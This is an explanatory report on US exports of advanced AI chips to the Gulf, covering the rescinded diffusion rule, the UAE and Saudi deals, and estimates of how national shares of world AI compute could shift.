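# Does exporting advanced AI chips to allies change which countries lead in AI?

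## What has the United States agreed to export, and why is it disputed?

Since May 2025 the United States has agreed to let partner countries buy large numbers of its most advanced AI chips. The biggest agreements are with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, which want AI industries to reduce their dependence on oil and have the money and electricity to build them. American companies, led by Nvidia, design the best AI chips, and shipments to the Gulf need a licence from the US government. The government has restricted sales of these chips to China since 2022. In 2023 it extended the restrictions to the UAE and other countries, out of concern that China could obtain chips through intermediaries.

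The agreements have split opinion in Washington, including within the administration that negotiated them. Supporters think the United States will stay ahead if the world builds on American chips and American companies run most of them. Opponents fear that the United States is moving its most valuable new infrastructure abroad and helping to create new AI powers. Much of the argument is about quantities, which officials and journalists have stated in several units.

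### Chips, training and power

An AI model is a program that carries out a very long series of mathematical operations. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that performs huge numbers of those operations at once. Nvidia's H100, B200 and GB300 are examples.

Companies use accelerators to train models and to run them for users, which is called inference. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, describes training in a 2025 rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. A new model produces meaningless output, so its developer feeds it large quantities of data while an algorithm evaluates the results and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until the output improves. For the most advanced models, this takes thousands of accelerators and several months or more. A company can spread inference over many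 sites, and users get answers sooner when the sites are nearby. The same accelerators can generally do either job, so a data centre that opens to serve users in Africa and Asia could later train models.

"Compute" is the usual word for the computing power available for AI. Counting chips is a poor way to measure it, because a new chip does several times the work of an old one. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents, which express a chip's peak speed as a multiple of an Nvidia H100's. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Both measures are based on peak speed, but a chip's actual performance also depends on its memory and the network that connects it to other chips.

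It also matters whether a figure describes a stock, meaning all the compute installed at a given date, or a flow, meaning what buyers add in a period. For example, a quota of 100,000 chips a year allows the same number of chips after three years as a total limit of 300,000.

Data-centre builders tend to measure capacity in electrical power. J. J. Kardwell, chief executive of the data-centre provider Vultr, said in a New York Times report that 50 megawatts would support about 25,000 of Nvidia's newest chips (the report also ran in the Oman Observer as *Is Trump trading away America's tech future?*, 2025). That works out to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, or 500,000 chips per gigawatt (GW). The Middle East Institute, a Washington research institute, used the same figure in January 2026. This ratio is a rule of thumb for one generation of hardware,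 and later chips may draw more power.

### The diffusion rule

The Gulf deals replaced a policy that never took effect. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the BIS framework, usually known as the diffusion rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions based on where the chips would be located and where the buyer had its headquarters.

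The exceptions sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland), and the other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies based in the top tier could generally buy chips for use there without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The bottom tier included China, Russia and Iran, and BIS would by default refuse exports to countries in it. All other countries were in the middle tier, and many of their governments were furious. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, counted some 150 of these countries in *Trump’s AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025), including India, Israel, Switzerland,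 Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

Chips could reach a middle-tier country by several routes, each with its own limit. The limits below come from the text of the rule. The conversions follow the White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which gives the main limits as numbers of "advanced GPUs" (graphics processing units, the most common kind of accelerator).

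| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit in the rule | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer and year | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, total installed in the country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million TPP | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | up to double | 100,000 |
| "National validated end user", per company and country, early 2025 | 633 million TPP | 40,000 |
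| The same, in 2027 | 5,064 million TPP | 320,000 |
| "Universal validated end user" | 7% of the company's own AI compute in any one country | depends on the company |

The figure of 50,000 chips per country, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* also cites, makes the rule look stricter than it was. Chips bought by companies that had passed a security review did not count towards that figure. Several such companies could operate in the same country, each with its own limit rising towards 320,000 H100-equivalents. A company such as G42, the UAE's state-backed AI firm, could have applied for this status.

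For the large American cloud companies, the universal status mattered more. It let a company headquartered in a top-tier country build data centres almost anywhere outside the bottom tier, provided it placed no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any single country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. One with a million H100-equivalents would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home and could have placed up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, including up to 70,000 in the UAE. To place 100,000 in the UAE, it would have needed about 1.43 million worldwide.

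These proportions applied to individual companies and did not guarantee the United States a particular share of the world's compute. The fact sheet gave a narrower purpose, "keeping frontier training at home". BIS set the national limits with the same aim. It estimated how large a cluster of chips the most advanced models would need and set the allowances about 12 months, or one generation, behind that requirement. However, it accepted that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad.

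The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, that it was withdrawing the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security told enforcement officials not to enforce it (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. A formal notice and a replacement were still to come, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis' alert *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The older licence requirement for the Gulf stayed in place, so Washington could still refuse any shipment, but it no longer had a published formula for how much to allow and began to settle quantities country by country. A US rule of July 2026 deals specifically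 with the UAE.

### The deals of May 2025

President Trump toured the Gulf in the same week. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes his agreement with the UAE on a ten-square-mile campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi. The campus is to have 5 GW of capacity, making it the largest outside the United States, and work has started on a first phase of 1 GW. G42 will build the campus and operate it with several American companies. Only US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google) and approved cloud providers may use the compute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that "American companies will operate the data centers". The statement does not specify a number of chips.

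The reported numbers come from unnamed sources. Reuters, in a report published by Malay Mail (2025), described a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025 until at least 2027, and perhaps until 2030. G42 would receive 20% of them, or 100,000 a year, and the other 80% would go to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle for their own data centres in the UAE. Bloomberg's Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025) reported the same quota and split in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*, and added that the terms could still change.

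The reports are less consistent about which chips the quota would cover. According to Reuters, the negotiators had left the definition of an advanced chip to a working group that had not yet been formed, and the term could cover either Nvidia's Blackwell chips or the faster Rubin chips that were to follow. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave the quota as 500,000 Blackwell chips a year. The Tom's Hardware report *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* said the quota would start with Blackwell and move to later generations as Nvidia released them. If so, the quota would provide more computing power with each faster generation, without any new negotiation.

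Hawkins and colleagues put G42's total under the deal at between 1 million and 1.5 million H100-equivalents, around four times what the company could have bought under the diffusion rule. The rule would have let a validated company hold 320,000 H100-equivalents in 2027. G42's quota is counted in new chips, at 100,000 a year for three years. The total of 300,000 chips is slightly below the rule's limit by number, but the estimate implies that each chip is worth between 3.3 and 5 H100s.

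A draft quota also does not ensure delivery. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, called the 500,000 chips a guaranteed import quota, but The New York Times noted that G42 still appeared to need licences and other approvals. In October 2025 Chavez found that many security conditions remained unresolved and that the planned campus had no binding oversight agreement like the one that governs Microsoft's earlier partnership with G42. The first licences under the deal covered data centres that American companies operate, and none of the chips were for G42.

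The campus's planned power also exceeds what the chips so far assigned to it would need. By the rule of thumb above, 1 GW would support 500,000 accelerators and the full 5 GW about 2.5 million, or five years of the entire reported quota. Chavez expected the first phase to hold around 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, a late Blackwell model. Those would draw about 200 MW, a fifth of the phase's power. Either the 100,000 are an early instalment or the campus will use far more electricity per chip than Kardwell's figure suggests.

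The UAE also agreed to invest in American data centres, but accounts of the terms differ. Reuters reported that G42 must build a similar facility in the United States for every one it builds in the UAE. The New York Times described the obligation as financial support for an American data centre to offset each one built for a US company in the Middle East.

Saudi Arabia's arrangements were commercial orders, with no reported national quota. The buyer is Humain, a new AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* recorded Nvidia's announcement that it would ship Humain 18,000 chips for a 500-megawatt data centre, and a $10 billion partnership announced by its rival AMD. Amazon and Humain also committed more than $5 billion to an "AI zone" on Amazon's own cloud systems. Patel and colleagues put Humain's plans at up to 500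 megawatts of AMD equipment and the same amount from Nvidia over five years. The first 18,000 chips, which are GB300s, would need only about 36 megawatts. Chavez reports that Humain aims for 6.6 gigawatts and 7% of the world's AI workloads by 2030.

The Saudi orders are smaller than the Emirati quota, but more of the hardware would be under local control. Humain expects to own and operate the Nvidia systems, while American firms would take four-fifths of the UAE's chips.

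### Approvals for G42 and Humain, and a wider programme

In November 2025 the US government authorised the two state-backed companies themselves, G42 and Humain, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it does not list. The limit for each company is about a third of G42's reported annual share and nearly double Humain's first order.

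At 2 kilowatts each, 35,000 chips need about 70 megawatts, a small fraction of the power for a 5 GW campus. The Middle East Institute called the number modest but argued that it mattered as a precedent, because the two governments now had a legal mechanism that could allow much larger sales. That is plausible, though the precedent does not guarantee further licences. The institute itself asked the department to publish its requirements and set a timetable for deliveries, because companies could not plan gigawatt projects without them.

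The United States has turned the idea behind the Gulf deals into a general policy. The American AI Exports Program promotes "full-stack" packages, which sell foreign customers chips together with the American models and software that run on them. The U.S. Department of Commerce invited groups of companies to submit packages from April 2026, according to its *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). Each standing offer must include hardware, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications. The hardware meets the American-content requirement if at least 51% of its value originates in the United States, according to Mondaq's legal summary, *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. Applicants must also name a target market and their foreign competitors there, and a proposal is given more weight if American involvement could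 affect whether the buyer chooses US or Chinese technology.

The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) announced in July that companies had submitted 78 applications. By November the department had chosen 33 groups and renamed the scheme American SI Exports, for "super intelligence", according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). The chosen groups still need export licences, but they get priority in applying for them, along with introductions to foreign governments and access to federal credit.

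It is hard to say how much the programme adds to exports. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that it could become a way to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. If they are right, the 33 designations are a poor guide to how many additional chips will leave the country. The bundling could still matter, because a customer that takes American models along with the chips has less reason to develop its own.

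### The case for spreading American AI

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, led the Gulf negotiations with Sriram Krishnan, its senior policy adviser for AI. Both had been venture capitalists, and they think about countries much as investors think about technology companies, expecting the winner to be the one whose products everyone else builds on. "We want American AI to spread," Krishnan told The New York Times. Sacks wrote after a meeting in the UAE that the country that builds its "partner ecosystem" fastest would win the competition with China.

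Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the American lead over China in chips was shrinking, and that countries with AI ambitions would turn to suppliers such as Huawei if they could not buy American. But in May 2025 Huawei had not yet exported any of its AI chips, and Patel and colleagues, who favoured the deals, judged that it lacked the capacity to do so. They saw this as a reason to sign up the Gulf states early. Officials on the other side thought it meant the United States had time to wait and demand stricter terms.

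A separate argument for the exports is based on electricity and does not depend on China. Kardwell said that American companies were looking abroad because the most power they could find at home that year was about 50 megawatts, while Gulf states could quickly build capacity for 100,000 chips or more. Patel and colleagues concluded that the deals would give American firms more compute, because those firms would use most of the Gulf's chips and Gulf investors would pay for data centres in the United States.

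### The case against building in the Gulf

Nine current and former US officials told The New York Times that they doubted the deals had adequate safeguards against China. They also feared that the world's biggest data centres would be in the Middle East instead of the United States by the end of the decade. One Trump administration official said the G42 deal could put the most powerful AI training facility of 2029 in the UAE.

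The worry predates Trump's return to office. In 2024 Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, G42's chairman and the UAE's national security adviser, proposed a similar 5 GW cluster to the Biden administration. Officials rejected it because they thought it would send AI jobs overseas and outsource infrastructure vital to national security. Some also feared that large chip sales might eventually help the UAE overtake the United States in AI.

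Jimmy Goodrich, a senior adviser to the research organisation RAND, compared the deals with the loss of flat-screen, solar and semiconductor manufacturing to countries that subsidised it. He expected American companies to remain the largest users of chips in the Gulf, but asked how much control they would have over equipment "sitting thousands of miles away in the desert". Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace could not see why an "America First" government would place a key industry's infrastructure abroad. Some senior Trump officials agreed, and Bloomberg reported that they were trying to slow the deals while the president was still on his tour.

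Defenders of the exports can point to the same Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV, which said the United States "would still hold the vast majority" of the world's computing power even if every announced and planned Gulf project went ahead. But the Gulf states would have significant capability on the best American hardware for the first time. Reuters went further and expected the region to become a third centre of power in AI.

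The officials and Bloomberg can both be right, because the officials were concerned with the largest single site and Bloomberg forecast the national total. If American companies ran 40 data centres of 1 GW each at home and Abu Dhabi completed its 5 GW campus, the campus would be five times the size of any American site, but the United States would still have eight times as much compute as the campus. Total compute matters most for serving customers and running many experiments at once. The size of the largest site matters more for training one very large model, at least while developers prefer to train such a model in one place.

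Vice President JD Vance promised in Paris in February 2025 that "the most powerful AI systems" would be built in the United States. Training the leading model of 2029 in Abu Dhabi would break that promise, even if most of the world's chips were still in the United States, and even if the developer were American. Under the reported 80/20 split, the developer would probably be American.

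## Where is the world's AI compute now, and is the American share falling?

About 72% of the AI compute that manufacturers have supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and about 10% in China. The American share of new supply has grown, reaching 78% in the first half of 2026. These figures are estimates, because no public register records where AI chips are. Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware and models. Epoch has measured national shares by counting known clusters of chips, by assigning chip sales to owners, and by tracing chips through customs records. Each method leaves something out, so comparing figures from different methods can suggest a decline that never happened.

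### Counting known clusters

A cluster is a set of AI chips on a shared network that can work on the same task. Researchers find clusters by searching company announcements and news reports, and record each cluster's location, owner, and number and type of chips. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's speed and add up the results for each country. If a company has not disclosed its chips, they estimate the number from the site's electrical power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a paper by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch and the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses this method.

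In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the known clusters and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Germany, Japan and France, once among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, had very small shares.

Epoch estimates that its data cover only 10% to 20% of global cluster performance, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website. There is much less public information about Chinese data centres than about American ones, so the data probably miss a larger proportion of China's clusters and distort the national shares. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds for this reason.

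Very large sites are easier to find. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that Epoch had counted more than 60 operating or under construction in July 2026. Their combined capacity was about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's AI compute. Only three of the top 60 were in China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Counts like this are a poor guide to national totals, since a country can have a lot of compute in smaller data centres.

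### Chip sales and the size of the world stock

Chip sales data are more complete, because a few companies design most of the world's AI chips. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI divides each company's reported revenue among its chip models, then uses prices to estimate how many chips the company sold. Epoch's *Methodology* lists separate estimates for Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer. Epoch then converts the chips into H100-equivalents based on their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

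In January 2026, Epoch estimated the world's stock of AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The chips alone need more than 10 GW of power, and a whole data centre typically draws about twice as much as its chips.

The world's total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). The compute sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at an estimated rate of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). The total cannot grow faster than sales for long, and its growth slowed to 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 (Epoch AI, *AI chips*).

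Even at the slower rate, more than 60% of the compute that existed in mid-2026 was less than a year old. A country's share therefore depends mainly on what it has received recently. If a country stopped installing chips, its share of the world stock would fall by more than half within a year, even if it kept every chip it had.

The size of the stock in mid-2026 is less certain. If January's 15 million grew at 2.6-fold a year, it would have reached about 24 million by July. Liang's figures imply a total of about 44 million, of which 12 million is 27%. That total may be too high, because the 12 million may include capacity at sites still under construction. The 24 million may be too low, because 15 million was a minimum and chip designers' deliveries have been speeding up. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents. A range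 of 24 to 44 million is wide but good enough to test claims about single countries.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch works out who owns this stock from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. The evidence for some buyers is limited, so Epoch runs its model many times with different assumptions and reports the middle result and a range.

Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% and that their share was falling.

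The 71% ownership figure is close to the 72% in the customs data, but it includes chips that the five companies keep abroad and leaves out chips in the United States that belong to anyone else. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not track location, and it notes that hyperscalers often build data centres in other countries. A chip that Microsoft installs in Abu Dhabi counts as Microsoft's, as it would in Virginia. If American companies take four-fifths of the chips that go to the UAE, as the reported agreement provides, the exports could lower the share of compute located in the United States but barely affect the share that American companies own. How much control ownership gives a company over chips in another country is a separate question.

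The ownership data do not show who uses the chips either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies, and Epoch assigns it to those companies. Nvidia also records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server manufacturer, so the chips may not start running in a data centre until weeks or months later.

China's share depends heavily on which chips are counted and how compute is measured. Epoch's ownership data exclude smuggled chips, which made up roughly a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, according to Epoch's separate median estimate. Including them would raise China's share from just over 5% to about 8%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same database but measures compute in electrical power instead of H100-equivalents, which puts China's share at about 11%. The share is probably higher by this measure because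 Chinese companies rely on less efficient chips, which use more electricity for the same amount of computation.

H100-equivalents also leave out much of what makes new chips better at inference. An AI agent working through a long task has to keep a lot of text in memory, so the size and speed of a chip's memory matter as well as its peak computing power. Epoch built an index for this kind of work and found that world capacity for it grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold for peak computing power. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73% of that inference capacity but only half of the peak computing power, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the index. China cannot legally buy the best Blackwell chips, so it is probably further behind in inference than in H100-equivalents. But the index measures potential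 output, and when Epoch tested the GB300 on a real model, Kimi K3, it got about half of what the index predicted.

### Tracing chips through customs records

Customs records are the best source for where AI chips are located because they show which country a shipment entered. Epoch uses shipments from Taiwan as a starting point because companies there package nearly all advanced AI chips, mounting the bare chip and its memory in a finished unit. Epoch combines customs records from around the world with estimates of domestic production, so that chips China makes for itself also count.

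Many chips reach their destination inside servers, which companies may assemble in a third country after the chips leave Taiwan. In the first half of 2026, Taiwan supplied 36% of American server imports and Mexico 34.5%, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. Counting only loose chips would miss these shipments, and counting chips both entering and leaving Mexico would count them twice.

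Epoch reported in October 2026 that 72% of the compute supplied since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. In the annual figures behind that total, published by the investment newsletter Banyan Hill, the American share of new compute was between 60% and 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. A Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), also gives the 78% figure. China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the compute, because its chips were slower.

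The newsletter's annual figures fit Epoch's total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that buyers acquired about 2.7 times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, and that the world stock tripled in 2025. If buyers acquired 1 unit in 2024, they acquired about 2.7 units in 2025, and the stock at the start of 2025 was half of that, or 1.35 units. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the first half of 2026 added about 2.6 units. Weighting the American share in each period by these amounts gives an average of 72%, the same as Epoch's.

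The customs data on their own imply that the American share of the stock rose from about 66% in mid-2025 to 72% a year later. Comparing that 72% with the cluster count's figure of about 75% for May 2025 would misleadingly suggest a fall, because the two figures come from different methods.

Customs data also have serious faults. Most countries publish trade statistics in broad categories that mix AI hardware with other goods. The United States has a customs code specifically for graphics processors, but Federal Reserve staff point out that the imports recorded under it are far smaller than Nvidia's production would suggest. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, found a similar gap for chips of all kinds. Recorded imports and domestic production together explained only half of the chips that Americans used in 2023.

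Two countries can also report the same trade differently. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference. Customs officers do not record who will use a server remotely, so customs data count the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia as Malaysian.

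These faults could easily move the American share by several percentage points. They are less likely to have created the upward trend, because evidence that does not depend on customs records also suggests a rise. The hyperscalers' share of ownership, which Epoch derives mostly from company accounts, rose over the same period. These five companies also invested $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), and they spend most of it in the United States. The Gulf agreements of May 2025 have therefore not yet reduced the American share. That may be because few of the promised chips had arrived by mid-2026, so the absence of a decline is weak evidence of what would happen if all of them did.

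### What the rest of the world has

If 72% of the compute supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, all other countries, including the Gulf states, Japan, India and those in Europe and Southeast Asia, together received about 18%. Their combined share of new compute was probably smaller in the first half of 2026, when all countries outside the United States, including China, received 22%.

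Figures for individual countries are patchy, and they come from different methods:

| Place | Available evidence |
|---|---|
| European Union | under 5% of world compute, according to MUFG |
| Japan | a marginal share of known clusters in May 2025, according to Epoch AI |
| India | 1.6% of world compute, according to ABP Live |
| Malaysia | among the largest AI chip importers relative to the size of its economy, according to ChinaTalk |
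| UAE and Saudi Arabia | part of the 18% that went to countries other than the United States and China |

The European figure comes from MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank research bulletin, which gives the United States 75%, China 15% and all remaining countries 5%. Those proportions resemble the cluster count, so they probably share its bias towards sites that companies have announced. ABP Live (2026), an Indian news outlet, does not explain where its 1.6% comes from. The figure is at least plausible given the Boston Consulting Group's estimate, in Mint's *The great compute buildout*, that India has 3% of the world's data-centre capacity of all kinds. Most of that capacity would be for ordinary computing.

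In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, ranked countries by their AI chip imports relative to the size of their economies. Singapore came third in the world, Malaysia fourth, Thailand fifth and Indonesia eighth. The ranking doesn't give Malaysia's share of the world total, but it suggests that Southeast Asia, like the Gulf, has received a lot of compute.

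### The ranking that puts the UAE second

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the data-centre company TRG Datacenters, gives very different figures. It lists 39.7 million H100-equivalents for the United States, 23.1 million for the UAE, 7.2 million for Saudi Arabia and 400,000 for China, which comes seventh. The data-graphics site Voronoi (2025) published a version of the ranking, and in 2026 *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi*, an article in the Croatian magazine Mreža, repeated the combined total of 79 million for the top ten countries. If the ranking counted only chips that were running, the UAE would already have more than half as much compute as the United States.

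The ranking's compute figures cannot describe chips in operation, because the whole world had only a little over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. The American figure alone is more than twice that, and the total for the ten countries is about five times that. The Emirati figure is also inconsistent with the ranking's own chip count. TRG Datacenters credits the UAE with 188,000 AI chips, which would make each one as powerful as 123 H100s, while Bloomberg's estimate of G42's quota implied that a new chip was worth between 3.3 and 5 H100s.

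The explanation is in the source of the data. TRG Datacenters used Epoch's cluster dataset, which includes sites that companies have only announced and marks them as "Planned". Adding up the largest planned sites in that dataset reproduces the ranking almost exactly for five countries:

| Country | Total in the ranking (H100-equivalents) | Large planned sites in Epoch's data | Which sites |
|---|---|---|---|
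| UAE | 23.1 million | 22.5 million | the 5 GW Abu Dhabi campus and a 1 GW part of it |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 7.1 million | two phases of a DataVolt campus at Neom, and Humain's second phase |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | 5.1 million | a proposed 3 GW data centre |
| France | 2.4 million | 2.4 million | one Fluidstack and three Sesterce sites |
| India | 1.2 million | 1.1 million | a Reliance data centre in Jamnagar |

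Epoch lists 2030 as the planned date for the full Abu Dhabi campus and 2031 for the second phase at Neom. It calls its estimate for the campus very rough because it is based only on the expected power and completion date. The ranking also seems to count part of the campus twice. Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster for OpenAI, is inside the 5 GW campus, but the dataset lists the two separately. That would explain why TRG Datacenters gives the country 6.4 GW of power, more than the planned campus would have.

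The American total has the same problem. The largest American site in the dataset, at 20 million H100-equivalents, is a rumoured Meta campus that Epoch marks as unlikely. The ranking's total of 39.7 million is hard to reach without it. China's figure is low partly because the dataset includes few planned Chinese sites and misses many existing ones. So the ranking compares what the Gulf hopes to have by 2030 with an incomplete list of what China has already built.

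Excluding the two large planned sites leaves about 600,000 H100-equivalents for the UAE, some of which may belong to other unfinished projects, and about 100,000 for Saudi Arabia. Both figures are approximate because the dataset contains rounded numbers and omits some sites, but they are far more believable estimates for 2025 than 23 million and 7 million.

### Chips for training, chips for inference, or none

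A country's share of world compute does not show what its chips are suited to. In a University of Oxford study, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins surveyed which AI chips the largest cloud companies offered in each of their "cloud regions". A cloud region is a group of nearby data centres from which a company rents out computing power.

The researchers sorted countries into three groups. "Compute North" countries host chips powerful enough for developing models. "Compute South" countries host chips better suited to inference, so they can run models trained elsewhere. "Compute Desert" countries have no AI chips in the public cloud. The researchers were partly interested in regulation, since a government may find it easier to impose rules on AI systems if the chips are on its territory.

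The study records which kinds of chip are available in a country, but not how many. One cloud region with training chips is enough to put a country in the same group as the United States. The study also covers only public clouds, so it leaves out clusters that companies build for their own use. The Gulf deals would matter more under this classification than in a comparison of national shares of compute. A host country could join the Compute North as soon as one large cloud company offered Nvidia's GB300 there, even if the country had less than 1% of the world's compute.

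## How far could the announced exports change national shares?

If the UAE took its full reported quota of 500,000 AI chips in 2026, it would receive just under 4% of the compute that manufacturers supply worldwide that year. By 2028 the same quota would probably be less than 2%, because world supply is growing fast. On one forecast, the whole 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would have between 1% and 2% of the world's AI capacity in 2031. But a country with so small a share can still have one of the world's largest data centres, which is part of Washington's concern.

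### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

One Nvidia GB200 chip does the work of about 2.5 H100s, according to *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025). The Gulf orders are mostly for the GB300, a later chip of the same generation, for which the same ratio seems to hold. G42 is building the first 1 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus for OpenAI, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that the first 200 MW will provide 253,000 H100-equivalents. The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* reported that the first phase would probably have 100,000 Nvidia chips. If both figures describe the same buildings, each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s and uses 2 kilowatts, which matches the rule of thumb for power.

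Lennart Heim of RAND estimated that the full 5 GW campus would support up to 2.5 million B200s, as quoted by Combs in *UAE chip deal*. The B200 is from the same generation as the GB200, so 2.5 is close enough for both.

The world would add about 33 million H100-equivalents of compute in 2026 if shipments grow at Epoch's rate for new compute, 2.5-fold a year. According to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 65.5% of the total for the five largest chip designers. That puts the total at about 4.5 million. At Epoch's rate, each quarter's shipments are about 1.26 times the previous quarter's, which gives 5.7, 7.1, 9.0 and 11.3 million for the four quarters of 2026.

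Adding the first two of those quarters to January's stock of 15 million gives about 28 million for mid-2026, which is within the earlier estimates' range of 24 to 44 million. The table rounds it to 30 million.

| Export | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock, mid-2026 | Share of world additions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for G42, and the same for Humain | 35,000 each | 87,500 each | 0.3% each | 0.3% each |
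| G42's fifth of the UAE quota, one year | 100,000 | 250,000 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Full UAE quota, one year | 500,000 | 1.25 million | 4% | 4% |
| Full Abu Dhabi campus | 2.5 million | 6.25 million | 21% | 19% |

The percentages are approximate. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. If the 33 million figure is equally uncertain, the full quota could be anywhere from 2.5% to 5.7% of the compute added in 2026.

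The last row's figure, a fifth of the world's stock, would make the UAE an AI power, but nobody can fill the campus this year. By the time the yearly quota had filled it, the world's stock would be many times larger, so the UAE's share would be much smaller.

### Why a fixed quota shrinks

The 4% applies only to 2026. If the UAE takes the same 1.25 million H100-equivalents every year while world supply grows, its share of new compute falls by the same factor. The table shows this for Epoch's current growth rate and for a much slower 1.5-fold a year.

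| Year | World additions, growing 2.5-fold | UAE quota's share | World additions, growing 1.5-fold | UAE quota's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33 million | 3.8% | 33 million | 3.8% |
| 2027 | 83 million | 1.5% | 50 million | 2.5% |
| 2028 | 206 million | 0.6% | 74 million | 1.7% |

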